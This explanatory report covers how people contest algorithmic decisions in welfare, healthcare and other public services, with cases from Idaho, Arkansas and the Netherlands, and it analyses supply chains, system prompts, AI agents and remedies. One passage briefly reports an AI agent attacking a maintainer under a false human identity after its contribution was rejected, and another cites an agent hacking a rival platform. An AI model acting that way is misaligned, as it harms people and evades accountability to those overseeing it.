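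The department had also decided on its own to postpone the launch, after federal officials said it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side temporarily. In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt for failing to take every reasonable step, though he called the question close. He ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring but refused to rewrite the temporary budget rules. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise reforms of whole state departments.

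By then the court had appointed a special master, an outside expert who would help the parties choose a new tool and be required to consult people who use the services (ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025)). In January 2026 the department was still "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

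The delay has done less damage than it might have because the court's protections stayed in place. Participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011 while the work goes on, and Medicaid pays trained representatives to help with appeals, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. Blocking the cuts restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The lawsuit was much more effective at stopping a bad formula than at producing a good one.

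### Five states, five algorithms

Even from a perfect hearing, a participant would not learn whether another state would have treated her better. Osman and colleagues at the research and advocacy group Upturn tried to find out by sending public records requests about home care algorithms to all 50 states. They received documents from fewer than half, and four states explicitly refused because of the vendors' commercial interests. The researchers obtained the algorithms themselves from only five states, three through the requests and two through documents agencies had already released.

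The algorithms that five states disclosed gave significantly different results for the same person. These differences weaken an agency's claim that its formula simply measures need, though they don't show which state is right, and the five states may not be typical of the other 45. A person could never get this evidence by appealing, because her own file contains only one state's result.

If people see an algorithm early enough, they can contest it without having to prove that a particular person's result was wrong. In 2018, Missouri's Medicaid agency published a draft algorithm before it had produced any results, and legal advocates and care providers worked with Upturn and others to audit it. They projected that more than half of the people then receiving care would lose it. After they talked with the agency, the final version removed far fewer people, though some long-standing recipients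 still lost their care.

### When nobody receives a decision

Dobbs and K.W. at least knew that their care had been cut, but some chains affect people without ever producing a decision about them. Nevada used a vendor's machine-learning score to count pupils "at risk", and the count determined how much extra funding schools received. According to unconfirmed figures, the count fell from over 270,000 pupils to under 65,000.

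Even a fall that large would not show how much money any school lost, because a state can pay more for each pupil it still counts. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a state divides $270 million equally among its at-risk pupils. If their number falls from 270,000 to 65,000, the amount per pupil rises from $1,000 to about $4,150. A school that received $240,000 for 240 pupils would then get about $125,000 if its count dropped to 30, but about $374,000 if it dropped to 90.

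A parent at the first school may notice only that a reading assistant has left. To find the cause, she would have to trace the staffing decision to the school's budget, the budget to the count, and the count to the vendor's scores. Even if she proved that her child belonged in the count, the school would get back about $4,150, too little to pay for the assistant. If the state always counted the lowest-scoring fifth of pupils, adding her child would push another child out.

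A parent who disputes her child's "at risk" score would have no obvious place to appeal. The school could correct the child's records but not the formula. A school district is better placed to object to the state's education department, because it has more to gain and can compare many pupils' scores with what their teachers know. But a dispute about what "at risk" should mean belongs with the legislators who decide what the money is for. European rights to an explanation would probably be little help in such a case, because they depend on a decision about a particular person.

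### What people need in order to contest

Court cases mostly involve people who found a lawyer. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises a 2024 study of what happens more generally when people are refused help with housing. Researchers interviewed 44 people in the urban north-east of the United States and in rural South India, including applicants, programme staff, and intermediaries such as lawyers, social workers and charity workers. The researchers chose cases without algorithms to learn how people already contest decisions.

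Applicants needed an explanation, but it was not enough, because some were afraid to object and others did not know the law. Access to a human reviewer was not enough either, because applicants might not be able to speak in a way that officials found convincing, and in India officials might ignore them. An intermediary did help, by staying with the applicant through the process, calming their fears, helping them build a case and making sure that officials replied. Many American applicants did not know whom to call, whereas in the Indian villages charity workers went from door to door.

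In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and whose knowledge of AI varied. Each considered a scenario in which a risk score had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The researchers took the scenario from a system that Amsterdam designed but never used. The system would have estimated the probability of an illegal rental after someone reported an address.

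The participants wanted information to help them understand the result and act on it, and a chance to discuss it with officials and outside advisers. They also wanted support from the city and from other people in the same position. They wanted to know who was responsible for what, which Eppink had struggled to establish even with the power to question officials under oath.

Neither study measured whether any of this makes appeals more successful, and both samples are small. The homeowners were responding to an imaginary problem, and people with a property to let may be more confident with officials than people who need somewhere to live. Even so, both groups wanted help from other people as well as a better explanation. In the Idaho case, the court also found that notice and reasons would mean little to a disabled person who had to appeal alone.

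The housing researchers also suggest that software could ask for more information before anyone refuses a case that is close to the threshold. That would help Tomas and Irene, who both scored just below one. It would have been less useful in Idaho, which had no single threshold and where each answer moved the budget up or down.

### What each route can change

An individual appeal is usually the quickest way to correct a fact about one person, but it does little about a faulty formula. Suppose that Idaho's formula gave too little to 15% of about 3,600 participants, or 540 people. If one in five of them appealed and 62% of those succeeded, 67 would get more money and 473 would not. Because the state calculated budgets every year, the 67 might have to appeal again the next year. Osman and colleagues say that in home care generally, a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged.

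| Route | What it can change | What it usually leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | One person's facts, score or award | The formula and other people's results |
| Class action or challenge to a rule | Notices, secrecy, appeal procedures, and sometimes the use of the formula | The programme's total budget and the choice of a replacement |
| Political challenge | The formula, the thresholds, the budget, and whether to automate at all | Harm that people have already suffered, unless legislators provide a remedy |

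A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which spreads the cost of experts and makes patterns visible. Few of Idaho's participants could have spent $50,000 testing a formula to recover one year's cut. But many organisations that offer free legal help are not allowed to bring class actions, according to Osman and colleagues. The Arkansas case is useful to these organisations because its seven plaintiffs challenged the rule itself and obtained a statewide ban without a class action.

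Contesting a result in federal court may also be getting harder. Gillian Filyaw sued Nebraska officials, claiming that the notice ending her Medicaid coverage violated due process. Federal courts can order state officials to stop breaking federal law, but generally cannot make a state remedy a past violation. In August 2025 the appeals court whose decisions also bind federal judges in Arkansas held that she had not alleged an ongoing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. Her petition in *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. If other courts follow the ruling, a state could argue that a cut is already in the past by the time the person affected has found a lawyer. State courts would remain an option, as they were for the seven people in Arkansas.

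Osman and colleagues are wary of all legal and technical challenges. They argue that appeals use up advocates' time, and that debates about a formula's accuracy distract people from the political choice to ration care. They want advocates to campaign for universal home care instead of fairer automation. They are right that no appeal or audit will create money for people whom a state has decided not to fund. But Dobbs needed help getting out of bed that year, sooner than a campaign for universal care could have provided it. Their own Missouri example shows that technical work can support political pressure, because people learned from the audit how many of them stood to lose.

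Political decisions can also take away what people have won in a lawsuit. In 2022 Idaho's legislature approved money for better services under the settlement, and some of it went to higher payments for care providers while the new budget tool was delayed. The overview from January 2026 lists withdrawing that money as a possible saving. Together with an earlier cut, this would leave providers' rates 10% lower than in September 2025. The amount of a participant's protected budget would stay the same, but she might find it harder to hire a caregiver.

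## What changes when companies and AI agents make up the chain?

A single state department ran the chain in Idaho, yet participants needed court orders to see one formula and one publisher's booklet. When several companies supply the software, the affected person may not know whom to ask, and the agency may not know either. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools and other agents, make this harder because they can choose the steps of a chain while working on a case.

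### From a general model to one decision

In an algorithmic supply chain, several organisations help produce and use an AI system, passing data between them. Typically, one company trains a general model and rents out access to it. Another adapts the model to a field such as health, a third builds it into a product, and an employer, insurer or public agency uses the product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. If such a service works poorly on some people's faces, the monitoring software will too, and a university investigating a student may not know whose service misread the face.

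Suppose Irene's agency buys a product that drafts funding recommendations. A developer trained the language model, a health software company adapted it to summarise assessors' notes, and a third company combined the summaries with a points calculator. The assessor wrote that Irene's daughter comes by most mornings to do up her mother's buttons, but the model shortened this to "manages dressing". The calculator gives Irene no points for dressing, so she again ends up in level 3. This time the mistake is in a sentence that a model wrote, not in a box that someone ticked, and the agency has no contract with the company that adapted the model.

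Outsiders can see only part of these networks. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used automated web searches, starting from 36 developers of large models, to collect more than 13,000 documents, and extracted from them relationships among about 9,700 organisations. But public documents leave out private deals, and a recorded link between two companies does not show which decisions about people depend on it.

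### The accountability horizon

When many people help to cause something, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. This is known as the problem of "many hands", and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to it and to three other barriers to accountability she identified: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while denying liability for them. The problem of many hands can arise within one organisation, as Eppink discovered when Idaho's officials all pointed to one another.

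Supply chains also make it harder to see who is involved. Software companies used to assemble components into a finished product, but now each company may keep running its own part as a service and can change it after the sale. Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point past which a participant cannot see the rest of the chain. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the organisations one step further away. Irene's agency knows the company that sold it the product, but may never have heard of the model's developer. The developer may not know that anyone uses its model to allocate home care.

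This makes it hard for anyone to assess the risks. The developer knows how the model was built and tested, and the agency knows how people use it, but a good assessment requires both. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that better documentation of each model would be enough, because it would not show how the organisations are connected. Tracking the flow of data between them could help. So could a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that people have a right to know who has received their personal data. But an organisation that does not know the recipients' identities can name categories of recipient instead, and a category such as "providers of software services" would not tell Irene which company to write to. In the SCHUFA case, which involved a chain of two companies, the lender at least knew who had supplied the score.

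Data protection law may also place the main responsibility on a party with little control. It would probably treat Irene's agency as the "controller", which is primarily responsible for the use of her data, and the model's provider as a "processor" that follows the agency's instructions. In practice the provider may dictate the contract and control the model, while the agency cannot see how it works. The Court of Justice looks at the facts rather than the labels in a contract, but a regulator or a claimant has to raise the issue first.

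Cobbe and colleagues' account is conceptual, and they did not measure how far along the chain particular organisations can see. A national agency with a large budget could presumably obtain more information from its suppliers than a small employer that accepts standard terms online.

### Where a complaint stops

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical chain of hospital software. One company's software turns doctors' speech into text, another company stores the text in patients' records, and a third uses the records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that works better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. As a result, the sepsis predictions get worse in some hospitals, and doctors respond more slowly to high-risk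 patients.

The hospitals see only that the sepsis model is failing, so several drop it. The sepsis company loses customers even though it changed nothing, and a replacement that reads the same records may fail in the same way. The sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists. Even if the companies find each other, the speech company can say that its product improved, and the sepsis company can say that its inputs changed. A patient who complains may go from one support desk to the next.

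Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm. They use "recourse" to mean stopping the harm, rather than learning how to get a different result next time. The table applies their terms to the mistaken summary of Irene's notes.

| Response | What it does | In Irene's case | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stops the harm | Stop using the summaries | The agency, if the product works without them |
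| Repair | Restores the person's position | Correct the entry on dressing and move her to level 4 | The agency |
| Reparation | Compensates for the loss | Pay for the care she missed | The agency or a supplier, depending on the law and the contracts |
| Prevention | Stops it happening again | Test whether summaries leave out people's needs | The health software company, perhaps with the developer |

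A reviewer like Leila can read the original note and correct Irene's result without knowing which company caused the mistake. But that company may never learn of the complaint, and its software would then keep leaving similar facts out of other people's summaries. Irene's agency depends on its suppliers to fix the software, whereas Idaho's department could change its own formula.

The agency has legal duties to Irene, but its power over its suppliers comes mostly from its contracts with them. Hopkins and colleagues describe model providers whose terms are non-negotiable and disclaim responsibility, leaving customers to bear the consequences. Providers also reserve the right to change or withdraw a service, according to Cobbe and colleagues. An agency could threaten to leave, but switching models may mean retraining staff, rebuilding software and testing everything again.

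Buying everything from one company would not necessarily solve this. A single supplier could more easily trace a fault through its own systems and fix it, but it could also hide the fault or blame the hospital for misusing the product. With many small suppliers, a hospital can switch more easily, but the companies may not know of one another. In a market between these extremes, a records company that connects several models might notice when one of them changes. Hopkins and colleagues based these predictions on simplified markets and did not follow any real complaints.

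Dependence on a few models could also leave some applicants rejected by every company. Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five wrongly refuse a given applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five rent the same model and it makes the same errors for each, the chance is one in ten. Real insurers would fall between these extremes because they add their own data and rules.

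### Instructions that other companies cannot see

Companies can also change a language model's behaviour without retraining it by adding a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that normally takes priority over it. The developer can write one set, and the company that builds a product can add another. In Irene's chain, one company might tell the model to keep summaries under 50 words, while the agency tells it to list every need. If the model follows the word limit, the note about buttons may disappear, and the agency will not see why.

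*Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) explains that each organisation sees only the instructions it adds. Asking the model does not reliably reveal the others, since some providers instruct their models to keep prompts confidential. An agency that notices biased results therefore cannot tell whether they came from its own instructions, someone else's, or an interaction between the two.

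The researchers tested how much it matters where a piece of information appears in a model's input. They gave six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 40 invented scenarios about allocating resources in areas such as social services, finance and healthcare. In each scenario, the model had to rank four cases by priority. The researchers told the model, in either the system prompt or the user's message, which of 50 demographic groups the person asking belonged to. This should not have affected the ranking, because the cases were other people's.

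Moving the user's identity from the user's message to the system prompt changed some rankings. In a scenario about organ transplants, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user was described as Black in the user's message, and A, C, B, D when the description was in the system prompt. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Four cases form six pairs, and these two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. In five of the six models, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the neutral ones than stating it in the user's message. The pattern was less consistent when the prompt only hinted at the identity through the person's tastes and habits, and the larger models then departed further from the neutral ranking when the hints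 were in the user's message.

The experiment is good evidence that an instruction's position can change a ranking, but it does not show that any agency has treated applicants unfairly this way. The models date from 2024, the cases were imaginary, and the identity described was that of the person asking rather than the people being ranked. Like everyone else outside the companies that developed the models, the researchers could not see the developers' own system prompts.

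### When the steps are not fixed

In all the chains described so far, someone decided beforehand what order the programs would run in. With an agent, a person sets the goal and the software works out how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes three features that distinguish agents from ordinary language models. An agent determines its own method and can change it as new information arrives. It can call on tools and other AI systems. And it can act directly, for example by making a payment, instead of just presenting information to a person.

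Irene's agency might replace its scoring, funding and priority programs with an agent instructed to recommend the right care for each applicant. For Irene, the agent might read the assessor's form, get a summary from another model and look up the funding rules. For Tomas, whose needs are similar, it might also request his hospital records. The steps in a conventional supply chain can vary too, since one program's output may determine whether another runs, but a programmer has written those branches in advance and an auditor can list them.

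If the path varies by chance, equal treatment is harder to guarantee. Suppose the agent requests hospital records in 70% of cases like these. For two applicants with identical files, the chance that it requests records for only one is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The records might not change either result, but a test on one file would no longer show how the agency treats everyone with the same facts, and Irene could not assume that a successful appeal by someone in her position would help her.

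The intermediate results would also be text instead of scores and levels. This could be an improvement, because "Says she manages, but her daughter does her buttons most mornings" preserves a doubt that "level 3" leaves out, and a reviewer could understand it without knowing the points system. But a later summary can drop the part about her daughter, or a model may add a plausible detail that nobody reported, and checking for such errors is harder than checking whether 57 is below 60.

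### Who answers for an agent?

Regulators usually assume that an organisation understands the risks of its own activities and can control them. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, argue that agents weaken both assumptions. A bank that uses an agent may be liable for a risk that a supplier knew about but kept confidential, that no supplier noticed, or that arose only when several suppliers' products interacted. Under their approach, the bank would still be the main party responsible, but regulators would also consider what the suppliers contributed, knew and could have prevented.

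They also say that organisations have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring creates evidence that they knew about a problem, and an organisation that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. They think organisations should use technical limits to keep an agent from making decisions outside the intended range, rather than rely only on later review, because the agent may already have acted by the time anyone reviews its decision.

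For the affected person, existing law is less confused than this may suggest. Reed and colleagues see no basis in the GDPR for an organisation to escape liability by saying that its AI acted autonomously. They report that the data protection authority rejected a similar defence from the Dutch tax authority, which had argued in the childcare benefits scandal that no human had personally decided to discriminate. Irene could therefore hold her agency responsible even if it did not understand its agent, but she might not get an accurate explanation or a lasting repair.

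*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes a more pessimistic argument, that some arrangements of people, institutions and software leave nobody who can answer for the result, however hard everyone tries, unless the arrangement changes. The researchers drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to write 20 diagnostic questions, each about a condition that prevents accountability. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, they found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one public incident, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution, and the agent then attacked him. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

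That incident happened, but it is a poor model for a benefits office, because Irene knows which agency refused her and the agency cannot hide behind a false name. Nguyen and colleagues also chose OpenClaw as an illustration, so the 17 conditions are little evidence of how common such arrangements are. To support their claim that agents can break free of constraints, Reed and colleagues cite another incident, a July 2026 newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform. Neither incident was a decision about someone's benefits, insurance, credit or job. For those decisions, the two papers rely mainly on reasoning about how agents work, which is a sensible ground for caution but doesn't show how often people would be harmed.

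### Are software steps easier to trace than human ones?

A defender of automation could reply that human chains aren't very transparent either. A bank employee with a bad gut feeling about a customer may leave no record of it. Software can log the data it received, the version that ran, each tool it called and what it passed on. Researchers could later recalculate Allegheny County's faulty risk scores, which would have been impossible with a caseworker's unspoken reasoning from 2016.

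This argument is strongest when the log covers the people as well as the programs. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, in which organisations record appropriate information throughout the decision process, including its human parts. An investigator could then see who chose the threshold, what the reviewer had on her screen and what the model produced.

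In a supply chain, however, the log may be split among several organizations. The agency has the final recommendation, the product company has the record of calls to the model, and the developer may have replaced the version of the model that wrote the summary. Cobbe and colleagues add that companies may not know what to keep, because they don't know who will later ask them for an account. Legal duties to keep records can help, but only if someone can combine the records.

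Agents also make a log harder to interpret. Reed and colleagues warn that a model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation that may not be true, and that running the same case again may give a different response. But a record of an agent's actions can be useful even if its explanations are unreliable. If the log shows that the agent never opened the assessor's notes, Irene's daughter can point to the sentence about the buttons and ask for a new decision.

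## Which remedies would give people a real part in the outcome?

A log of what a program did helps Irene's daughter only if an official can act on it. Some proposed remedies let people see how a result came about, and others give someone the power to change it. Most work poorly alone. Hardly anyone seems to have tested them in a working chain of algorithms, so much of the evidence comes from cases where the remedy was missing.

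### A record of every step

When a chain produces a wrong result, people often cannot find the step that went wrong. A step record would combine the programs' logs with a note of who supplied each piece of data and when, and what any official changed. Widlak, van Eck and Peeters ask for part of this in *Towards Principles of Good Digital Administration*, arguing that an agency must be able to give a citizen the source, date and content of the data behind a decision.

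In one reported case, Simone bought a house in Amsterdam and received two property tax bills, one of them for a house down the street. The city works out who owes the tax by linking land registry data to data on buildings and residents, and someone had assigned the second house to her by mistake. When she complained, staff checked the city's own copy of the data, which contained the mistake, and replied after fourteen months that she owned the house. The land registry listed an investment fund as the owner, and the city conceded after she sent proof to the municipal ombudsman. A step record would have shown the staff which original data to check.

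Old software may need expensive changes to produce such records. Privacy advocates could also object, because a full record puts in one place facts about a person that agencies used to hold separately. An agency can reduce the privacy risk by storing a pointer to each source instead of another copy of the data.

### Scores that keep their doubt

Tomas's reviewer could not know that his level 3 was nearly a level 4. The EDPS recommends that systems show how certain a result is and refer unclear cases to a person, for example when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. It warns that a program may continue even after detecting high uncertainty, unless its designers have built in a way to refer the case to a person.

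Each algorithm in a chain that assigns a category would have to pass on the score and its margin of error too. An agency could then send everyone near a threshold to a reviewer. If applicants' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, reviewing everyone within two points of any of Irene's four thresholds would mean reading 16% of files. Widening the range to five points would raise that to 40%. Budget holders will therefore want a narrow range, even if the assessment is too imprecise to justify one.

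There is little evidence that reviewers use such information well. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. Displaying the system's confidence is a sensible response, but the study, as the EDPS describes it, does not show that this works. A program can also report high confidence in a result based on bad data. Allegheny County's software had no indication that the zeros it received were wrong, so reviewers need to see the inputs as well as the margin of error.

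### Rules that outsiders can run

A faulty formula may not stand out in any single file. Outsiders can find the fault if the agency publishes the questions, weights and thresholds, along with test cases to check that their copy of the formula gives the official result.

Secrecy can make it impossible to challenge a decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how a school district in Houston used a statistical method to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts. The company that designed the method refused to release its code or methodology. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this had violated their right to due process, because they could not meaningfully challenge the decisions. The audit of Missouri's draft algorithm is a more hopeful example of what outsiders can do when they see the rules in time.

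Vendors object that publication exposes trade secrets, and agencies worry that people will tailor their answers. That worry is stronger for fraud detection than for benefits, because cheats can use a published list of warning signs to avoid detection, whereas the conditions for benefits are already in the law.

Van Eck would rely more on inspection. She finds it strange that citizens and judges should have to understand algorithms, and wants a regulator to check regularly that each system applies the law properly. A judge could then concentrate on the individual decision. She told Radboud Recharge that she can buy milk without understanding every step from the cow to the cooler, because she knows it meets quality requirements. But a regulator can miss problems, and publication gives other people a chance to notice them.

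### Overrides and the "Kafka button"

An override lets an official set aside a result that is plainly wrong, and Australia's Ombudsman wants delegates to have this power. The official should have to write down the reason and the evidence, so that the applicant can respond to them and a colleague can check them.

Managers who monitor overrides should compare long periods, because monthly counts vary widely by chance. Suppose every reviewer in an office is equally inclined to override, and does so in 5% of cases. If each handles 100 files a month, chance alone will give nearly all of them anywhere from one to nine overrides, so the monthly list in Paul's office would mostly reflect luck. Over 2,000 files each, the range narrows to roughly 80 to 120. Managers should also look at which applicants and which rules the overrides concern and, as Leila's manager does, check a sample of approvals.

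Van Eck goes further in an interview, PONT Data&Privacy's *Marlies van Eck* (2021), saying that every automated decision system should have a "Kafka button", a way to depart from the program when someone invokes exceptional circumstances. Her example is a law that treats people as residents of a municipality if they live there "for the most part". A programmer has to turn this into a number, such as 80% of the time. Someone who alternates between home and a job abroad may meet the law's definition but fail the program's test. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* similarly recommends giving assessors flexibility when a situation is too complex for an online form.

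A Kafka button lets applicants raise a problem themselves, whereas an ordinary override depends on an official noticing it. The staff time required depends on how many people press the button. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 2% of people press the button and each case takes 45 minutes, the work comes to 1,500 hours, or about one full-time job. If 20% press it, the work would take ten people.

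### Returning to the step that failed

Overriding the final decision in a chain leaves the original error in place, and the next annual assessment may produce the same wrong decision again. It is better to correct the step where the error arose and rerun the later steps.

Whether a reviewer can do this depends on her powers. Lyons, Velloso and Miller describe two kinds of review in Australian law. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, law and policy, and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, and can order the original decision-maker to decide again. If the agency then runs the same program on the same answers, the applicant gets the same result. Lyons and colleagues therefore ask whether a new decision can leave out an input that the agency used in error.

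To rerun a decision from March, the agency needs the rules and data that applied then, and it may have overwritten both. A rerun could also pick up an unrelated change and leave the person worse off. People will hesitate to report mistakes if doing so could lose them money, so the agency should run the calculation as a trial first and show them the result.

### Three principles for linked agencies

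A fresh run is hardest when the later programs belong to someone else. Widlak and colleagues argue that three familiar principles of good administration fall short here, and they add a safeguard to each.

| Established principle | Its usual meaning | Added safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | The agency shows how it reached the decision, and the citizen can defend herself. | Procedural completeness: the agency explains how others collected and shared the data as well as how it decided. |
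| Accountability | The agency answers for its decisions. | Factual assessment: an official can examine the person's real situation instead of rereading the database. |
| Proportionality | The decision does not burden the citizen excessively. | Central correction: the government corrects an error centrally, so the citizen need not chase it from agency to agency. |

The case of Piet and his father illustrates factual assessment. The father was in hospital and needed long-term care. One agency decided he was eligible and passed a starting date to another, which collects patients' contributions. The second agency began charging €850 a month three months before the care started, so the charges included about €2,550 for care he had not received. Piet sued and lost because the judge ruled that the second agency could trust the date it had received automatically. Under the proposed safeguard, an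 official would have had to ask whether the father was receiving the care.

Saskia's case is the best argument for central correction. She reported her car stolen in April 1998. The police found it the next day and told the vehicle registry that the theft had ended, but they did not tell her. The registry therefore listed her as the owner again, and she received tax bills and fines for years. In 2011 she got her name removed, which stopped new demands but did not cancel the old ones.

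In 2014 Saskia wrote to the mayor of Rotterdam, whose office investigated and pressed the police to look into the case. The police apologised, and the tax authority agreed to cancel what she still owed. But the registry refused to change its past entry, saying that this would harm "the integrity of the registry". The collection agency refused to refund the fines because it had already passed the money on to the government, and she was still in debt.

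In her 2021 interview, van Eck described a government plan for a "no wrong door" rule. A citizen could report a problem at any counter, and the government would have to trace it through all the agencies involved. Victims of identity fraud were already getting such help. Van Eck thought it would be even better if the government actively fixed errors at a central point. Saskia's experience supports this view. The mayor's office gave her roughly the help a "no wrong door" official would, and two agencies still refused. A contact point therefore needs the power to correct the data and to require each agency to reopen its decision.

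The registry's objection deserves an answer, since other people may have relied on its old entries. It could keep the original entry and attach a dated correction, which would preserve the history and stop anyone from using the old entry to bill Saskia. A central office with access to many registers would also be an attractive target for hackers, and could spread its own mistakes widely. Agencies may resent an outsider reopening their files. Widlak and colleagues chose their cases because each involved an error, so the cases show how corrections fail but not how often. They acknowledge that writing principles is easier than making agencies follow them.

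### Pausing the effect

If a cut in care takes effect only after the review, the agency pays for any delay. Suppose 200 people each challenge a cut of five hours a week. The agency must provide 1,000 disputed hours of care for every week the reviews take, or 4,000 hours over four weeks and 20,000 over twenty. This gives it a reason to finish quickly, which it lacks when applicants go without those hours while they wait.

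Finance officials can fairly object that some of these hours go to people not entitled to them, and that a pause may encourage weak challenges. HMRC's second launch is modest evidence that an agency can delay a suspension and still find ineligible claimants. A legal right to a pause is not enough if staff or software fail to apply it, as Ginger Elder found in Arkansas. A pause also doesn't help someone like Irene, who is applying for the first time, has nothing to continue, and would need a provisional award instead.

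### One applicant, twice

Viktor, an invented applicant, is 71 and receives 14 hours of home care a week. At his yearly assessment, the assessor copies an old note saying that he lives with his son, who has since moved out. The scoring program deducts eight points for help at home, so Viktor scores 55 instead of 63, which puts him in level 3 and cuts his care to nine hours. The table shows his case at each step of the chain without any remedies, and then with a step record, a pause, and a correction at the source followed by a fresh run.

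| | Without the remedies | With three remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | "Level 3: nine hours a week from Monday." | It adds: "Lives with adult son: minus eight points. Source: last year's assessment." |
| Viktor's reply | In week 3 he sends a doctor's letter about his arthritis, which nobody disputes. | In week 1 he phones to say that his son has moved out. |
| Care during the review | Nine hours | Fourteen hours |
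| The review | In week 10 a reviewer sees "level 3" and the doctor's letter, and confirms the level. | In week 3 an official checks the son's new address, corrects the entry and reruns the programs. |
| The outcome | In week 20, after a neighbour helps him obtain his file, a second reviewer moves him to level 4 by hand. | The new score is 63, and Viktor stays in level 4. |
| Care lost | 100 hours | None |
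| Next year | The old note lowers his score again. | The assessment starts from the corrected entry. |

If the son had still lived there, the agency would have provided 15 extra hours of care because of the pause. The step record does most to change Viktor's part in the decision, because he can see from it what he needs to say. With only a pause, he would have kept his hours for a while but still sent the doctor's letter. If a housing agency had copied the note about his son and reduced his rent support, none of the three remedies would have applied to that reduction, and he would have needed the contact point as well.

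### Checking the whole network for hazards

All these repairs begin after something has gone wrong. System safety, an approach from fields such as aviation, looks for dangerous combinations beforehand. It treats safety as a property of the whole system of people, software and institutions.

Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, applied it to Dutch social security. They used documents and interviews to map the organisations involved and what each wants and can do. Then they listed unacceptable losses, including wrong payments, unjustified investigations, and people missing benefits they are entitled to or being unable to exercise their rights. From these they worked back to three hazards: flawed logic in an algorithm, flawed information, and citizens misunderstanding the role of algorithms.

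Next they drew diagrams of who controls what, and what feedback each one receives. An algorithm calculates a benefit, an employee uses the result, a manager instructs the employee, and a ministry and parliament set the conditions for all of them. The analysts looked for actions at each level that could lead to a loss. For example, an agency may receive a figure through SUWInet, the network agencies use to exchange data, that is late or that another agency defines differently, and so calculate the wrong benefit. Checking the benefit formula would not reveal this. Segeren and colleagues suggest common definitions, better communication between these agencies, and a map of which systems and policies depend on one another. Pel had found that nobody in the Netherlands was responsible for looking for problems between agencies, and someone given that job could start with this method.

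The method has not yet been shown to prevent harm. It works best where people agree on what counts as unsafe, such as a plane crash. Dutch agencies must suit their decisions to the individual while treating everyone equally, and serve citizens while policing them. Segeren and colleagues found it hard to turn their broad hazards into specific safety rules, and left that step out. The method mainly requires expert time, and such a large map is hard to manage. Someone also has to act on the findings, but the Dutch algorithm supervisor had no formal powers of its own at the time of the analysis.

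### Leaving some systems unlinked

A map of dependencies may show that a link isn't worth having. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that the most effective way to limit harm from algorithms is to ask whether one is appropriate, and not use it if it isn't. The same question applies to each connection between systems. Four systems have six possible pairs and eight have 28, so the number of places where definitions can clash grows much faster than the number of systems. Research summarised by Leiden University suggests that more complex programmes produce more administrative errors, although the researchers call for further study of whether technology reduces or increases them.

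Agencies have the strongest reason to keep their systems separate when one agency's data mean something different to another, and when a wrong result would do harm that is hard to undo. HMRC's travel records met both conditions. Agencies could also link their systems more loosely, so that a match can prompt a question to a family but cannot stop the family's payments.

Officials who fight fraud will object to losing a source of evidence, and some citizens will object too. Some people will face more paperwork and miss out on benefits that an automatic exchange would have given them. Segeren and colleagues count a missed benefit as a loss, just as they do an unjustified investigation.

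### A rule built by the people it affects

If the chain works as intended but its priorities are unfair, corrections won't help. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people set the priorities themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. Employees called dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and each might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day.

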